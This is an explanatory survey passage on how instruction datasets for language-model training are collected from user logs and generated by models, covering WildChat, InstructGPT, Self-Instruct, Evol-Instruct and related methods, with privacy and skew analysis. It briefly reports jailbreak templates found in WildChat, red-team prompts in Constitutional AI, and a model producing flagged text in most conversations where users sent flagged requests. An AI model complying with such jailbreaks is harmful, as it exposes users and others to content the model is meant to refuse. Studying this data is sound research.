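The results also depended on the embedding model. Average pairwise distance was weak at detecting both balance and variety with one model, reasonable at both with another, and good only at balance with a third. Before trusting a score, developers can run a small version of this test on their own data. They can use instructions that people have already sorted by task to build sets with 10, 20 and 30 tasks of equal size, then check whether the measure ranks the sets correctly. Adding a batch of paraphrases or gibberish to one of the sets would show how much each inflates the measured diversity.

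## Collecting instructions from users

Someone has to gather instructions before developers can use diversity measures to choose among them. People are the most direct source, and developers reach them in five main ways.

A company with a product can use its logs, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's instructions. Researchers without a product can offer a free chat service. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) published conversations from a website where visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare two.

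ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online, and it was used to train Vicuna, an open chat model from March 2023. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues asked volunteers to write both the instructions and the assistant's replies.

Finally, developers can pay people to write instructions. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote those in the Dolly dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the UK and US censuses, and focused on value-laden and controversial subjects.

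| Source | Size | Languages | Dates | Consent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (customers) | 26,584 instructions for reward model training, 31,144 for policy training | About 96% English | From early 2021 | Repeated notice | Users of OpenAI's test interface |
| WildChat | 1.04 million conversations | 68, with 53% of turns in English | April 2023 to April 2024 | Two-step opt-in | Anonymous visitors from 204,736 IP addresses |
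| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | 154, with 78% of turns in English | April to August 2023 | Terms of use | Visitors from 210,479 IP addresses, mostly hobbyists and researchers |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations | 41, with 92% of turns in English | In use by March 2023 | Users chose to share | ChatGPT users |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 opening instructions | 35, with 56% of turns in English | Released in 2023 | Notice that the data would be public | Over 13,500 volunteers |
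| Dolly | 15,011 instructions | English | Released in 2023 | Written for the dataset | Company employees |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | English | Released in 2024 | Recruited for the study | Crowdworkers with pseudonymous profiles |

The language counts aren't comparable. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues, who use a different detector and ignore languages with few instructions, count 65. The shares of English are more informative.

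OpenAssistant is larger as an instruction set than as a collection of conversations. Only 10,968 of its conversations are complete, and another 52,159 consist of a single opening instruction with no reply yet. These unanswered instructions are of little use for supervised fine-tuning, but developers can generate new responses to them. Developers can also generate new responses to the instructions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where most of the replies come from Vicuna. Zheng and colleagues argue that the instructions are valuable even if developers replace the answers.

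WildChat has continued to grow, but a newer log isn't necessarily a better sample of what people now ask for. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses WildChat-4.8M, a later release with conversations up to July 2025. The later months contain huge spikes in daily conversations, apparently from activity that isn't conversation, so the researchers use only the data from before September 2024.

### How OpenAI collected InstructGPT's instructions

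OpenAI couldn't begin by collecting instructions from its logs, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 instructions and instead wrote text for it to continue. Ouyang and colleagues give the realistic example of a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy", with two names filled in and the third left blank. So OpenAI asked its labelers to write three kinds of instruction.

- **Plain:** The labeler invented any task, with a request to keep the tasks varied.
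- **Few-shot:** The labeler wrote an instruction with several example inputs and answers, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and their labels.
- **User-based:** The labeler wrote an instruction for a use that someone had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate labeler first turned them into vague, high-level tasks.

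OpenAI turned each few-shot instruction with $K$ examples into $K$ training items, each using one example as the question and the other $K-1$ as context. An instruction with five labelled tweets would give five items but only one task. The supervised training set has 11,295 labeler-written items, so the labelers invented fewer different tasks than that.

OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. It then collected the instructions people sent the model through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it could use their data for training. It left out data from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get there. This was probably good for privacy, but it meant the instructions came from people experimenting with a model rather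 than from the public using the resulting apps.

The researchers then processed the instructions in four ways.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" removed near-copies by looking for instructions with a long shared beginning. This works well when a customer puts fixed text first and changes only the end. It misses templates where the changing part comes first, such as an article followed by "Tl;dr:". It can also discard different requests that follow the same long introduction.

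They also limited each customer to 200 instructions. The paper's main text says this limit was per user, but the appendix says it was roughly 200 per organization. A company with 50 users could contribute 10,000 instructions under the first limit but only about 200 under the second.

To keep the models from learning sensitive details, they filtered the training data for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.

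The last step was to divide the data into training, validation and test sets by customer, so that no customer appeared in both training and test data. Suppose a recipe website sends 150 versions of "Write a cheerful introduction to this recipe". If OpenAI had split the instructions at random, some versions would have ended up in the test set, and a model could have scored well on them just by learning this customer's template. Splitting by customer makes the test closer to meeting a new person with new needs. (The main text and appendix disagree here too about whether "customer" means a user or an organization.)

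The policy training set had 6.0 instructions per customer on average, far below the cap, so the cap presumably affected only the heaviest users. The policy validation set had 31.6 per customer and came from only about 500 customers, compared with about 5,200 for training, so each customer had much more influence on it.

Commissioned instructions also differed from customers' own in the finished sets. In the supervised data, the median labeler-written instruction was 324 tokens long, while the median customer instruction was 67. The few-shot examples probably account for much of this. OpenAI's contractors marked 0.9% of the supervised training set, which was 89% labeler-written, as containing sensitive content. They marked 6.9% of the reward model's training set, which was 80% customer instructions. Paid writers can fill a known gap, but they don't need the answers to their instructions, and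 they seem less likely than real users to bring up sensitive subjects.

### How user data is skewed

#### Heavy users

A few people write a large part of most logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded 3,099 hashed IP addresses from WildChat-4.8M, which removed 677,000 conversations, about 218 per address. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" wrote a significant proportion of OpenAssistant. They had encouraged participation with points and leaderboards, which may have increased the imbalance.

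#### Repeated templates

Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven popular jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into producing content it would normally refuse. They found 9,845 uses, many of them exact copies of text circulating online. One template, for sexually explicit stories, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of instructions into 20 topic clusters and found that two contained many instructions with the same template, possibly submitted by scripts. They deliberately left such duplicates in the release.

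#### Early adopters

Zheng and colleagues say most visitors to their website were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users test the models and send adversarial and explicit requests early on. People trying out a model also like to paste in test questions, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the dataset may contain questions from MT-Bench and MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge.

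It's hard to predict what an audience will ask for. Zhao and colleagues thought WildChat's users, who found it through a website for AI developers and through Reddit, might ask many coding questions. But in a sample of 1,000 conversations, only 6.7% were about coding and 61.9% were creative or assisted writing. LMSYS-Chat-1M had a similarly technical audience, but most of its questions were about coding and software. The two teams classified requests differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring both datasets, found topic clusters unique to each, such as requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat and chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

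#### Dominant languages

Over 17% of OpenAssistant's turns are in Spanish, compared with under 3% in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. Because recruitment is partly luck, developers who want a particular mix of languages should set it deliberately.

#### Expectations about the model

Users also adapt their requests to what they think a model can do. For example, customers sent different requests to GPT-3 than to InstructGPT. Another example is in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where OpenAI's moderation tool flagged something the user wrote in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B but only 3% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat. In those conversations, Vicuna-33B produced flagged text 95% of the time and Llama-2 6%. Users may have learned which model would comply. The counts include duplicates, though,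 so a few persistent users could account for part of the difference.

Old logs are therefore a poor guide to what users will ask of newer models. Someone using Vicuna in 2023 had little reason to ask it to repair a large program or work on a spreadsheet for an hour. Even a perfectly representative sample of those conversations would lack the requests people make only once they believe a model can handle them.

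### What a per-user cap changes

Suppose a log contains 1,000 instructions. One person sent 500 requests for stories, five programmers sent 60 requests each for code, and 200 people each asked for one email. If user $u$ sent $n_u$ instructions, a cap of $c$ keeps the smaller of $n_u$ and $c$. As everyone in this example asks for only one kind of thing, kind $k$ has the share

$$p_k(c)=\frac{\sum_{u\in U_k}\min(n_u,c)}{\sum_{u}\min(n_u,c)}$$

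where $U_k$ is the group of users who ask for kind $k$. The last column of the table is the effective number of clusters, with each kind as one cluster.

| Cap per user | Stories | Code | Emails | Total | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 2.80 |
| 50 | 50 (10%) | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 500 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 10 (4%) | 50 (19%) | 200 (77%) | 260 | 1.90 |
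| 1 | 1 (0.5%) | 5 (2%) | 200 (97%) | 206 | 1.16 |

Capping each person at 50 instructions cuts the story writer's share of the set from half to a tenth, but code rises to half the set because the programmers are barely over the limit and lose few instructions. Tighter caps even out how much each person contributes, but they make the mix of tasks less balanced.

Whether that's a problem depends on the aim. Emails should dominate if the set is meant to reflect how many people want each kind of help. If it's meant to cover many tasks, the developer also needs a limit or a minimum for each task. The table also doesn't show variety within a kind. Emails requested by 200 people probably differ from each other more than 200 stories requested by one person.

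A cap only works if the developer can tell users apart. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, which a developer can use to apply a cap. The cap is only approximate, because one person can have several addresses and everyone in an office may share one. A cap is harder to apply to LMSYS-Chat-1M, which provides less information about its users (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026).

### What follow-up messages reveal

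Logs often contain a user's reaction to a response. After asking for an email declining Thursday's meeting, someone might write "Perfect, thanks" or "Too long, and I didn't ask you to apologise". *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users click on rating buttons, so these messages are a much larger source of feedback.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, looked for user reactions in 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. They gave GPT-4o nine signs of satisfaction, such as praise or gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a correction or a request for revision. It found dissatisfaction in 9.1% of conversations and satisfaction in 3.7%. Its labels matched human judgments reasonably well for satisfaction but less well for dissatisfaction, with Cohen's kappas of 0.69 and 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).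 Dissatisfaction may be harder to label because a request like "make it shorter" can be a complaint or just the next step in the work.

To make a preference pair, Shi and colleagues used the conversation before the disappointing response as the instruction and the disappointing response as the rejected response. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted, such as shorter emails without apologies, and then used that summary to write a preferred response. The users never saw these new responses, so their complaints are evidence of what was wrong with the original but not of whether the replacement fixed it. In another version, the model being trained wrote both the preferred and the rejected response.

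The full WildFeedback dataset has 20,281 pairs. Shi and colleagues compared it with UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset with instructions from various existing collections, by training three small models on two versions of each dataset. They say that WildFeedback consistently gave better results, but on AlpacaEval 2 it did so in five of the six comparisons with a correction for response length and in only three without it. GPT models labelled the complaints, wrote many of the preferred responses and judged the results, so a shared bias could affect all three steps.

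Wang and colleagues rely more heavily on complaints. Their method, DRIFT, first trains on 491 preference pairs from WildFeedback, each containing a response that dissatisfied a user and a revision that satisfied them. It then builds new pairs from other responses that dissatisfied users. For each one, the current policy sees the complaint and an instruction to improve, then writes a new response. DRIFT treats the new response as preferred and the original as rejected, updates the policy with DPO and repeats the process.

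The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WildBench consists of difficult requests from WildChat users. SPIN, a rival method, treats responses that satisfied users as preferred and the policy's own responses as rejected. Iterative DPO uses two responses from the policy, one written with knowledge of the complaint and one without.

| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
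|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.66 | 37.69 | 39.73 |
| 491 real pairs only | 49.11 | 42.67 | 42.06 |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.86 | 20.56 | 29.00 |
| Iterative DPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.94 | 41.18 | 40.14 |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 examples | 51.06 | 43.79 | 41.49 |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 examples | 51.69 | 46.64 | 42.72 |

DRIFT did best, but the 491 real pairs account for more than half of its gain in win rate and most of the gain after correcting for length. On WildBench, most of the improvement came from the later rounds. A second round didn't always help. With the full data, the 14B model's win rate fell from 48.63 after the first round to 45.33 after the second.

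DRIFT and iterative DPO both use conversations with complaints, and differ mainly in where the rejected response comes from. DRIFT's advantage therefore probably comes from its rejected responses, so these experiments don't show that user-collected instructions are more diverse.

The complaints are useful because they identify requests that a deployed model handled badly. But choosing only those requests changes the mix of instructions. About 87% of the conversations that Shi and colleagues examined had no clear reaction, and someone who gives up and closes the page leaves no complaint. Users are also more likely to complain about problems they can see. They'll notice an email that is too long, but may miss a plausible error in a tax calculation. Some complaints shouldn't influence training at all, such as anger at a refusal to write something harmful. Shi and colleagues added an instruction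 to keep responses safe, but acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

### Privacy and consent

The first objection to using people's conversations is that they may not realise what they have agreed to. LMSYS-Chat-1M got consent through terms of use, which people often accept without reading. WildChat's process was clearer, because users first agreed to a statement about collection, use, sharing and retention, then confirmed in a separate window that the researchers could publish their data. But both services were free, and WildChat offered access to GPT-4, so someone who can't afford a subscription may feel they have little choice but to agree. OpenAssistant's volunteers arguably gave the best-informed consent, because they took part in order to contribute to a public dataset. Consent is more doubtful for ShareGPT, since someone who shares a funny conversation hasn't necessarily agreed to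 its use in model training.

Consent from the user also doesn't cover other people. A request to improve an email to a colleague may include the colleague's name, illness and phone number. Developers therefore try to remove personal information. Zheng and colleagues removed whole conversations in which they detected it. Zhao and colleagues used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in at least ten languages. WildChat contains 68 languages, so protection may be weaker in the others. Filters like these can't reliably catch a description that identifies someone without naming them, such as "the only dentist in my village". In OpenAssistant, volunteers could mark messages containing personal information for moderators to review. This may catch such descriptions, but more people then read the message.

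Information that helps developers correct for skew can also expose users. WildChat includes each user's hashed IP address, country, state and browser details. Developers can use these to limit how much data comes from heavy users or to keep one person's requests out of both training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues say it isn't feasible to trace a conversation to an individual, but acknowledge that researchers could link conversations from the same user. Linked conversations can identify someone even if each is harmless alone, for example if one mentions an employer, another a child's school and a third a rare disease. PRISM's detailed profiles involve a similar trade-off, because they let researchers check whose views the data represents but also give an outsider more to match against other records.

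A developer who only needs a training set can avoid some of this risk by applying the cap and the split first, then deleting the user identifiers before sharing the data. Other researchers then couldn't check the cap or choose a different one. Deleting identifiers also leaves personal details in the text, and once other people have downloaded a public dataset, its makers can't reliably remove a conversation from every copy.

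## Generating new instructions from example instructions

Logs contain only requests that people have already made, and many developers have no logs. Developers can also show a language model a few example instructions and have it write more.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) generates new instructions from examples in a loop, using the model's own instructions as examples in later rounds. It used GPT-3 without any instruction training, so the method doesn't require a model that already follows instructions well.

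### How Self-Instruct works

The researchers and their labmates wrote an initial pool of 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. Each round then has five steps.

1. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and leaves Task 9 blank. GPT-3 continues the list, up to Task 15 at most.
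2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of answers. The prompt for this step includes 12 examples that are and 19 that aren't.
3. GPT-3 writes instances of each task, which consist of an output and, where the task needs one, an input. It normally writes the input first, but for classification tasks it starts with the answer and writes an input to fit.
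4. The program discards any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one is 0.7 or more. It also discards instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", and instances with obvious faults, such as an output that repeats the input.
5. The surviving tasks join the pool.

Classification tasks are handled separately because GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all had the same answer. For example, when the task was to spot grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences.

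Suppose one of the eight examples is "Write a polite letter to a neighbour about loud music", and GPT-3 continues the list with four instructions. We assume that no other instruction in the pool is more similar to these four than the letter example is.

| New instruction | ROUGE-L with the neighbour letter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a polite letter to a neighbour about a barking dog | 0.76 | Discard |
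| Write a polite letter to a landlord about a broken heater | 0.67 | Keep |
| Decide whether a restaurant review is positive or negative | 0.11 | Keep |
| Describe the picture in one sentence | 0 | Discard because of "picture" |

The barking-dog instruction has 11 words and the original has 10. They share eight words in the same order, so the score is 2 × 8 / (11 + 10), or 0.76. The landlord instruction shares only seven, so its score is 0.67.

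For the review task, GPT-3 starts with the label "negative" and writes a matching input, such as "The soup was cold and nobody apologised". The landlord letter needs no input, so GPT-3 writes the letter directly. Both instructions join the pool and can become examples in the next round. The threshold of 0.7 is quite loose, though, since it lets in the landlord letter, which is hardly a new kind of task.

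### What the original set contained

Wang and colleagues generated 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances for about $600. One author then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had an appropriate input and 58% had an acceptable output. All three parts were valid in 54% of cases.

For preference training, developers can replace the bad outputs but not the bad inputs, which are part of the instruction. By this count, at most 79% of the items were usable as instructions.

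Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the set raised its score on 119 unseen language-processing tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. (This score is also ROUGE-L, but here it measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.) Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer at all, because the original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 50,000 examples from T0's public tasks is a better baseline than the original model, and it scored 37.9.

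The researchers also wrote 252 instructions for everyday uses such as email and programming. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5 percentage points of the same InstructGPT model. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer, but they had helped write the test instructions. The test may slightly favour Self-Instruct, since people from the same group also wrote the seeds.

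On this test, the model almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions. Using a stronger InstructGPT model to rewrite the outputs improved the results by 10%, so poor responses were at least part of what limited the model.

### Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions

Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) built on Self-Instruct but used a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the resulting 52,000 examples. This is the Alpaca set that Zhang and colleagues mixed with coding problems.

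*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) started with only 15 examples, in five groups of three. The researchers repeatedly showed an OpenAI model one group and sampled a fourth example. They never used the model's instructions as examples in later prompts. They sampled the instructions and inputs with a lot of randomness to encourage variety, then generated each output by always choosing the most probable next token.

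This produced 68,478 examples. A model then rephrased the instructions, which expanded the set to 240,670. The rephrasing varies the wording but adds no new tasks. The researchers checked 200 of the original examples and found that 56.5% were entirely correct, 4.5% had an incomprehensible instruction, 17.5% had an input that didn't match the task, and 21.5% had a wrong output.

Honovich and colleagues compared this set with Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of tasks written by people, keeping everything else in training the same. Scores with the generated set were 18 points higher on BIG-bench Hard and 16 points higher on LMentry, two benchmarks with tasks unlike those in standard language-processing datasets. Performance kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. This can be consistent with the plateau in Self-Instruct, because under a logarithmic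 trend each further gain of the same size requires doubling the set.

### Anthropic's early use in preference training

Anthropic was generating instructions for preference training before Self-Instruct appeared. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a simple, non-iterative method in which researchers prompted a large language model with about ten good human-written requests and sampled more. They used the generated requests only to train the policy, so nobody had to compare responses to them.

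In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used the same approach on a larger scale. They trained a harmless assistant by having a model judge responses against a short list of written principles. Many of their instructions were "red-team" prompts, which try to provoke harmful behaviour. They generated such prompts for both the reward model and the policy.

| Use | Human-written | Model-generated | Share generated |
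|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant, policy | 137,000 | 369,000 | 73% |
| Constitutional AI, fine-tuning and reward model, red-team | 42,496 | 140,335 | 77% |
| Constitutional AI, fine-tuning and reward model, helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 | 0% |
| Constitutional AI, policy, red-team | 42,496 | 631,477 | 94% |
| Constitutional AI, policy, helpfulness | 135,296 | 474,300 | 78% |

When people judged the responses, they also wrote the instructions, because crowdworkers compared responses while chatting with the model. Researchers used generated instructions when a model judged the responses or when training needed only a reward score, because generating them added almost no work.

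In the first project, the researchers found that the policy learned about equally fast from human-written and generated instructions, and they combined the two "for greater diversity". They don't report measuring that diversity. The human-written requests may have been fairly narrow, because roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers vetted them. Generated requests that closely resembled the human ones were probably safer to use, though, because the reward model had learned from similar conversations.

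### Rewriting instructions with Evol-Instruct

Self-Instruct gives little control over difficulty. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which repeatedly rewrites existing instructions. For each one, a program picks one of six operations at random and ChatGPT carries it out. Five of them make the instruction harder:

- Add a constraint or requirement.
- Deepen or widen the question.
- Replace general concepts with specific ones.
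- Require more steps of reasoning.
- Add complicated input, such as a table or code.

The prompts call for a version that is only "a bit harder", and most limit the addition to 10 to 20 words. The sixth operation is meant to broaden the set with a completely new instruction that is rarer than the original but in the same domain and of similar length and difficulty.

The table follows the meeting email through three invented rewrites.

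| Operation | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a short email declining Thursday's budget meeting. |
| Add a constraint | Write a short email declining Thursday's budget meeting. Don't give a reason, and suggest two other times next week. |
| Require more reasoning | Write a short email declining Thursday's budget meeting. Don't give a reason, and suggest two other times next week. Both times must suit Priya, who works mornings, and Tom, who is away until Wednesday. |
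| Broaden | Write a letter returning an honorary title to a village society. Thank the committee, avoid criticising the chairman, and propose two former members who could accept it before the June ceremony. |

The first two rewrites are still about declining the same meeting. Since the original stays in the set, they widen the set's range of difficulty but add almost nothing to its range of tasks. Only the third introduces a new situation, and it is still polite correspondence.

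After each rewrite, ChatGPT writes a response, and the program discards the new instruction in four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it asks for the same thing as the old one.
- The response contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that ChatGPT couldn't do the task.
- The response consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The instruction contains leftovers from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

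When a rewrite fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. The second rule is crude. It could discard a request for a short apology, because a good response would contain "sorry", and it lets through an impossible task if ChatGPT confidently makes up an answer.

The researchers started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds to produce a total of about 250,000. Each operation is equally likely, so only a sixth of the attempted rewrites are meant to broaden the set. If every rewrite succeeds, an instruction has a $(5/6)^4$, or 48%, chance of going through all four rounds without a broadening step, so nearly half the chains would consist of five versions of one task.

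They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of these instructions and compared it with Vicuna, trained on the same number of ShareGPT conversations. In human evaluations, their model's win rate was 12.4 points higher on their own varied test set of 218 instructions and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set. This shows that the mixture worked, but not how much the harder instructions and the broader ones each contributed.

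The evidence that rewriting makes instructions harder is better than the evidence that it makes them more diverse. ChatGPT rated the instructions as more difficult after each round, though it had also done the rewriting. *WizardLM* supports its diversity claim with a scatter plot in which the rewritten instructions look more spread out than those from ShareGPT or Alpaca. The plot reduces embeddings to two dimensions, which distorts distances. Adding a table or a block of code to an instruction can also move its embedding without changing the underlying task.

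### Planning before writing

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model think about the seed instructions before it writes new ones. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

For general requests, Yu and colleagues use about 4,000 filtered WildChat instructions as seeds, sorted into eight categories such as storytelling and programming. They give the model two seeds from the same category, and it lists what the seeds have in common, plans a similar instruction and then writes it. Both seeds come from one category because mixing storytelling with programming, for example, can lead to unnatural requests.

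For maths and science, the model is given two questions from s1k, a curated set of difficult problems, and writes a new question and its answer. The Answer-Consistency filter then has the model solve the new question several times from scratch, and keeps the question only if the most common answer matches the original.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the questions with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the answers. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark.

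| Training questions | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 |
| s1k seeds | 893 | 44.6 |
| Self-Instruct, solved with reasoning | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| Questions written with reasoning, solved separately | 5,000 | 53.4 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 2,926 | 57.2 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 10,000 | 58.7 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the gap between CoT-Self-Instruct's 53.0 and ordinary Self-Instruct's 42.7, but in the ordinary version the model also wrote its answers without reasoning. The third and fourth rows better isolate the effect of the questions, and they show an advantage of 3.9 points. Filtering CoT-Self-Instruct adds another 4.2 points despite removing 41% of the questions. With all sets cut to 893 questions, the filtered version still scored 54.2, against 49.1 for unfiltered Self-Instruct and 44.6 for s1k.

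General requests have no single correct answer, so Yu and colleagues used a different filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). It samples several responses to an instruction, scores them with a reward model and uses the lowest score as the instruction's score, on the assumption that a poor instruction tends to produce at least one poor response. They generated 32 instructions from each pair of seeds and kept the best of each group. Applying a single cut-off to the whole set instead would have changed the mix of topics, because typical scores differ between topics.

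They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from each source. The scores below are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with two judge models.

| Instructions | Unfiltered | Filtered with RIP |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| Self-Instruct with brief reasoning | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

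Telling the model to reason first didn't help, but the longer template, which makes the model compare the seeds and write a plan, did. The filtered sets are the fairest comparison with WildChat, because the seeds were themselves filtered WildChat instructions, and they show a gain of 4 points. Better performance doesn't show that the new instructions are more diverse than the old ones, because they could just be clearer or harder.

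*Autodata* (2026) extends the approach with Agentic Self-Instruct. An AI agent creates and curates the data as a human data scientist would, and an outer loop improves the agent. The method is designed to spend more computation on each example, because existing methods may not produce tasks hard enough for the strongest models.

### Drift towards the seeds

A model prompted with example instructions tends to produce similar ones. Self-Instruct needed at least 7,500 GPT-3 prompts to get 52,445 instructions, since each prompt contributed at most seven. Each prompt included six of the 175 human-written seed instructions, so each seed appeared in more than 250 prompts on average.

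Wang and colleagues compared every generated instruction with its most similar seed and found that a decent number had little overlap. But they measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which misses paraphrases, so we can't tell how many of these were new tasks. They also suspect that their method helps most with tasks common in GPT-3's pretraining text.

They advise making the seeds more diverse. If the examples include coding tasks, for instance, the model is more likely to write coding tasks. Developers can therefore count the generated instructions in each intended category and write new seeds for the sparse ones. Sampling seeds by category, as Yu and colleagues do, makes it easy to control the proportions, but it won't add a category that the seeds lack. Developers can also give the model a topic or a document to write about. Better seeds won't eliminate repetition, because it has other causes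 too.

### Accumulated errors

When a method reuses its own output, mistakes can spread. If 8% of the generated instructions in the Self-Instruct pool are invalid, as the manual check suggests, then about 15% of prompts with two generated examples contain at least one invalid instruction. Repeated rewriting is riskier because each version builds on the last. If every rewrite had a 5% chance of breaking the task, about 19% of instructions would be broken after four rounds.

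Self-Instruct limits the problem by including six human-written instructions in every prompt. It also uses a fixed set of seed tasks as examples when GPT-3 writes inputs and outputs, so the many wrong outputs never become examples. Honovich and colleagues avoid feedback altogether by using only their original 15 examples, though this gives them a narrower starting point. With Evol-Instruct, developers can run fewer rounds and check a sample after each.

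Wang and colleagues manually checked a random sample of the finished set, so their results don't show whether quality fell in later rounds. They also worry that the loop could amplify social biases, which a check for valid tasks wouldn't detect.

### Unanswerable tasks

Some generated instructions are impossible to follow, such as one to summarise a report that isn't provided. Self-Instruct's keyword filter removes some of these, and Evol-Instruct's "sorry" rule removes others.

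Answer-Consistency is a stronger remedy when a question has one correct answer. If a question about a leaking tank doesn't give the rate of the leak, repeated attempts will probably give different answers, and the most common one is unlikely to match the original answer. But the filter also removes valid questions that are too hard for the model, which narrows the range of difficulty. A bad question can also pass if the model makes the same mistake every time. RIP can help with open-ended requests if the reward model gives low scores to made-up answers.

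Real users ask unanswerable questions, as InstructGPT's trouble with false premises illustrates, so removing every such request would create a different gap. A developer could keep some of these instructions for preference training and pair each with a preferred response that points out what is missing or wrong.

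## Generating instructions from topics, personas and documents

A developer who starts from seed instructions usually finds gaps in the set only after the model has generated it. The developer can instead decide what each instruction should be about before the model writes it. In attribute sampling, the developer lists values for attributes such as topic, task type and answer format, picks one value of each, and puts them in the generation prompt. The developer can then see which combinations have no instructions and request them.

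### Covering the grid

Suppose a developer lists 20 topics, 10 task types, 8 personas and 5 answer formats. That makes 20 × 10 × 8 × 5 = 8,000 combinations. One of them might be household budgets, writing an email, a retired bus driver and a limit of 60 words.

If the developer draws 8,000 combinations at random with replacement, the chance of missing any particular one is $(1-1/8000)^{8000}$, or about 37%, so the draws cover about 63% of the grid. Going through a shuffled list of all the combinations covers the whole grid with 8,000 instructions. Random draws would need about 24,000 instructions to cover 95% of the grid and, on average, about 76,500 to cover all of it.

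The missing 37% is less serious than it sounds, as the table for 8,000 random draws shows.

| What the developer counts | Possible values | Average instructions for each | Expected number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Pairs of topic and task | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Topic, task and persona | 1,600 | 5 | 11 |
| All four attributes | 8,000 | 1 | 2,943 |

Systematic sampling matters more when the developer generates fewer instructions. With 400 random draws, the developer would miss about 27 of the 200 topic-task pairs. Using each pair twice, while rotating the personas and formats, would cover them all.

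### Senseless combinations and hidden duplicates

Some combinations make no sense, such as debugging a program about wedding speeches. If debugging suits only 4 of the 20 topics, the other 16 account for 640 senseless combinations. Removing them leaves 7,360, but debugging falls from 10% of the grid to about 2%. A developer who still wants 10% has to write more instructions for each remaining debugging combination. Leaving the senseless combinations in is worse, because the model may write a contrived request or ignore an attribute, and the labels then overstate the coverage.

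*MatrAIx* (2026), which describes a collection of 8.3 billion artificial personas, uses explicit dependencies between attributes and rules about which values are compatible to avoid implausible combinations. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) instead samples age, education, occupation and income from their joint distribution in census data, which should prevent combinations such as a nine-year-old surgeon. Rare combinations stay rare under this method, so a developer who wants broad coverage would have to oversample them.

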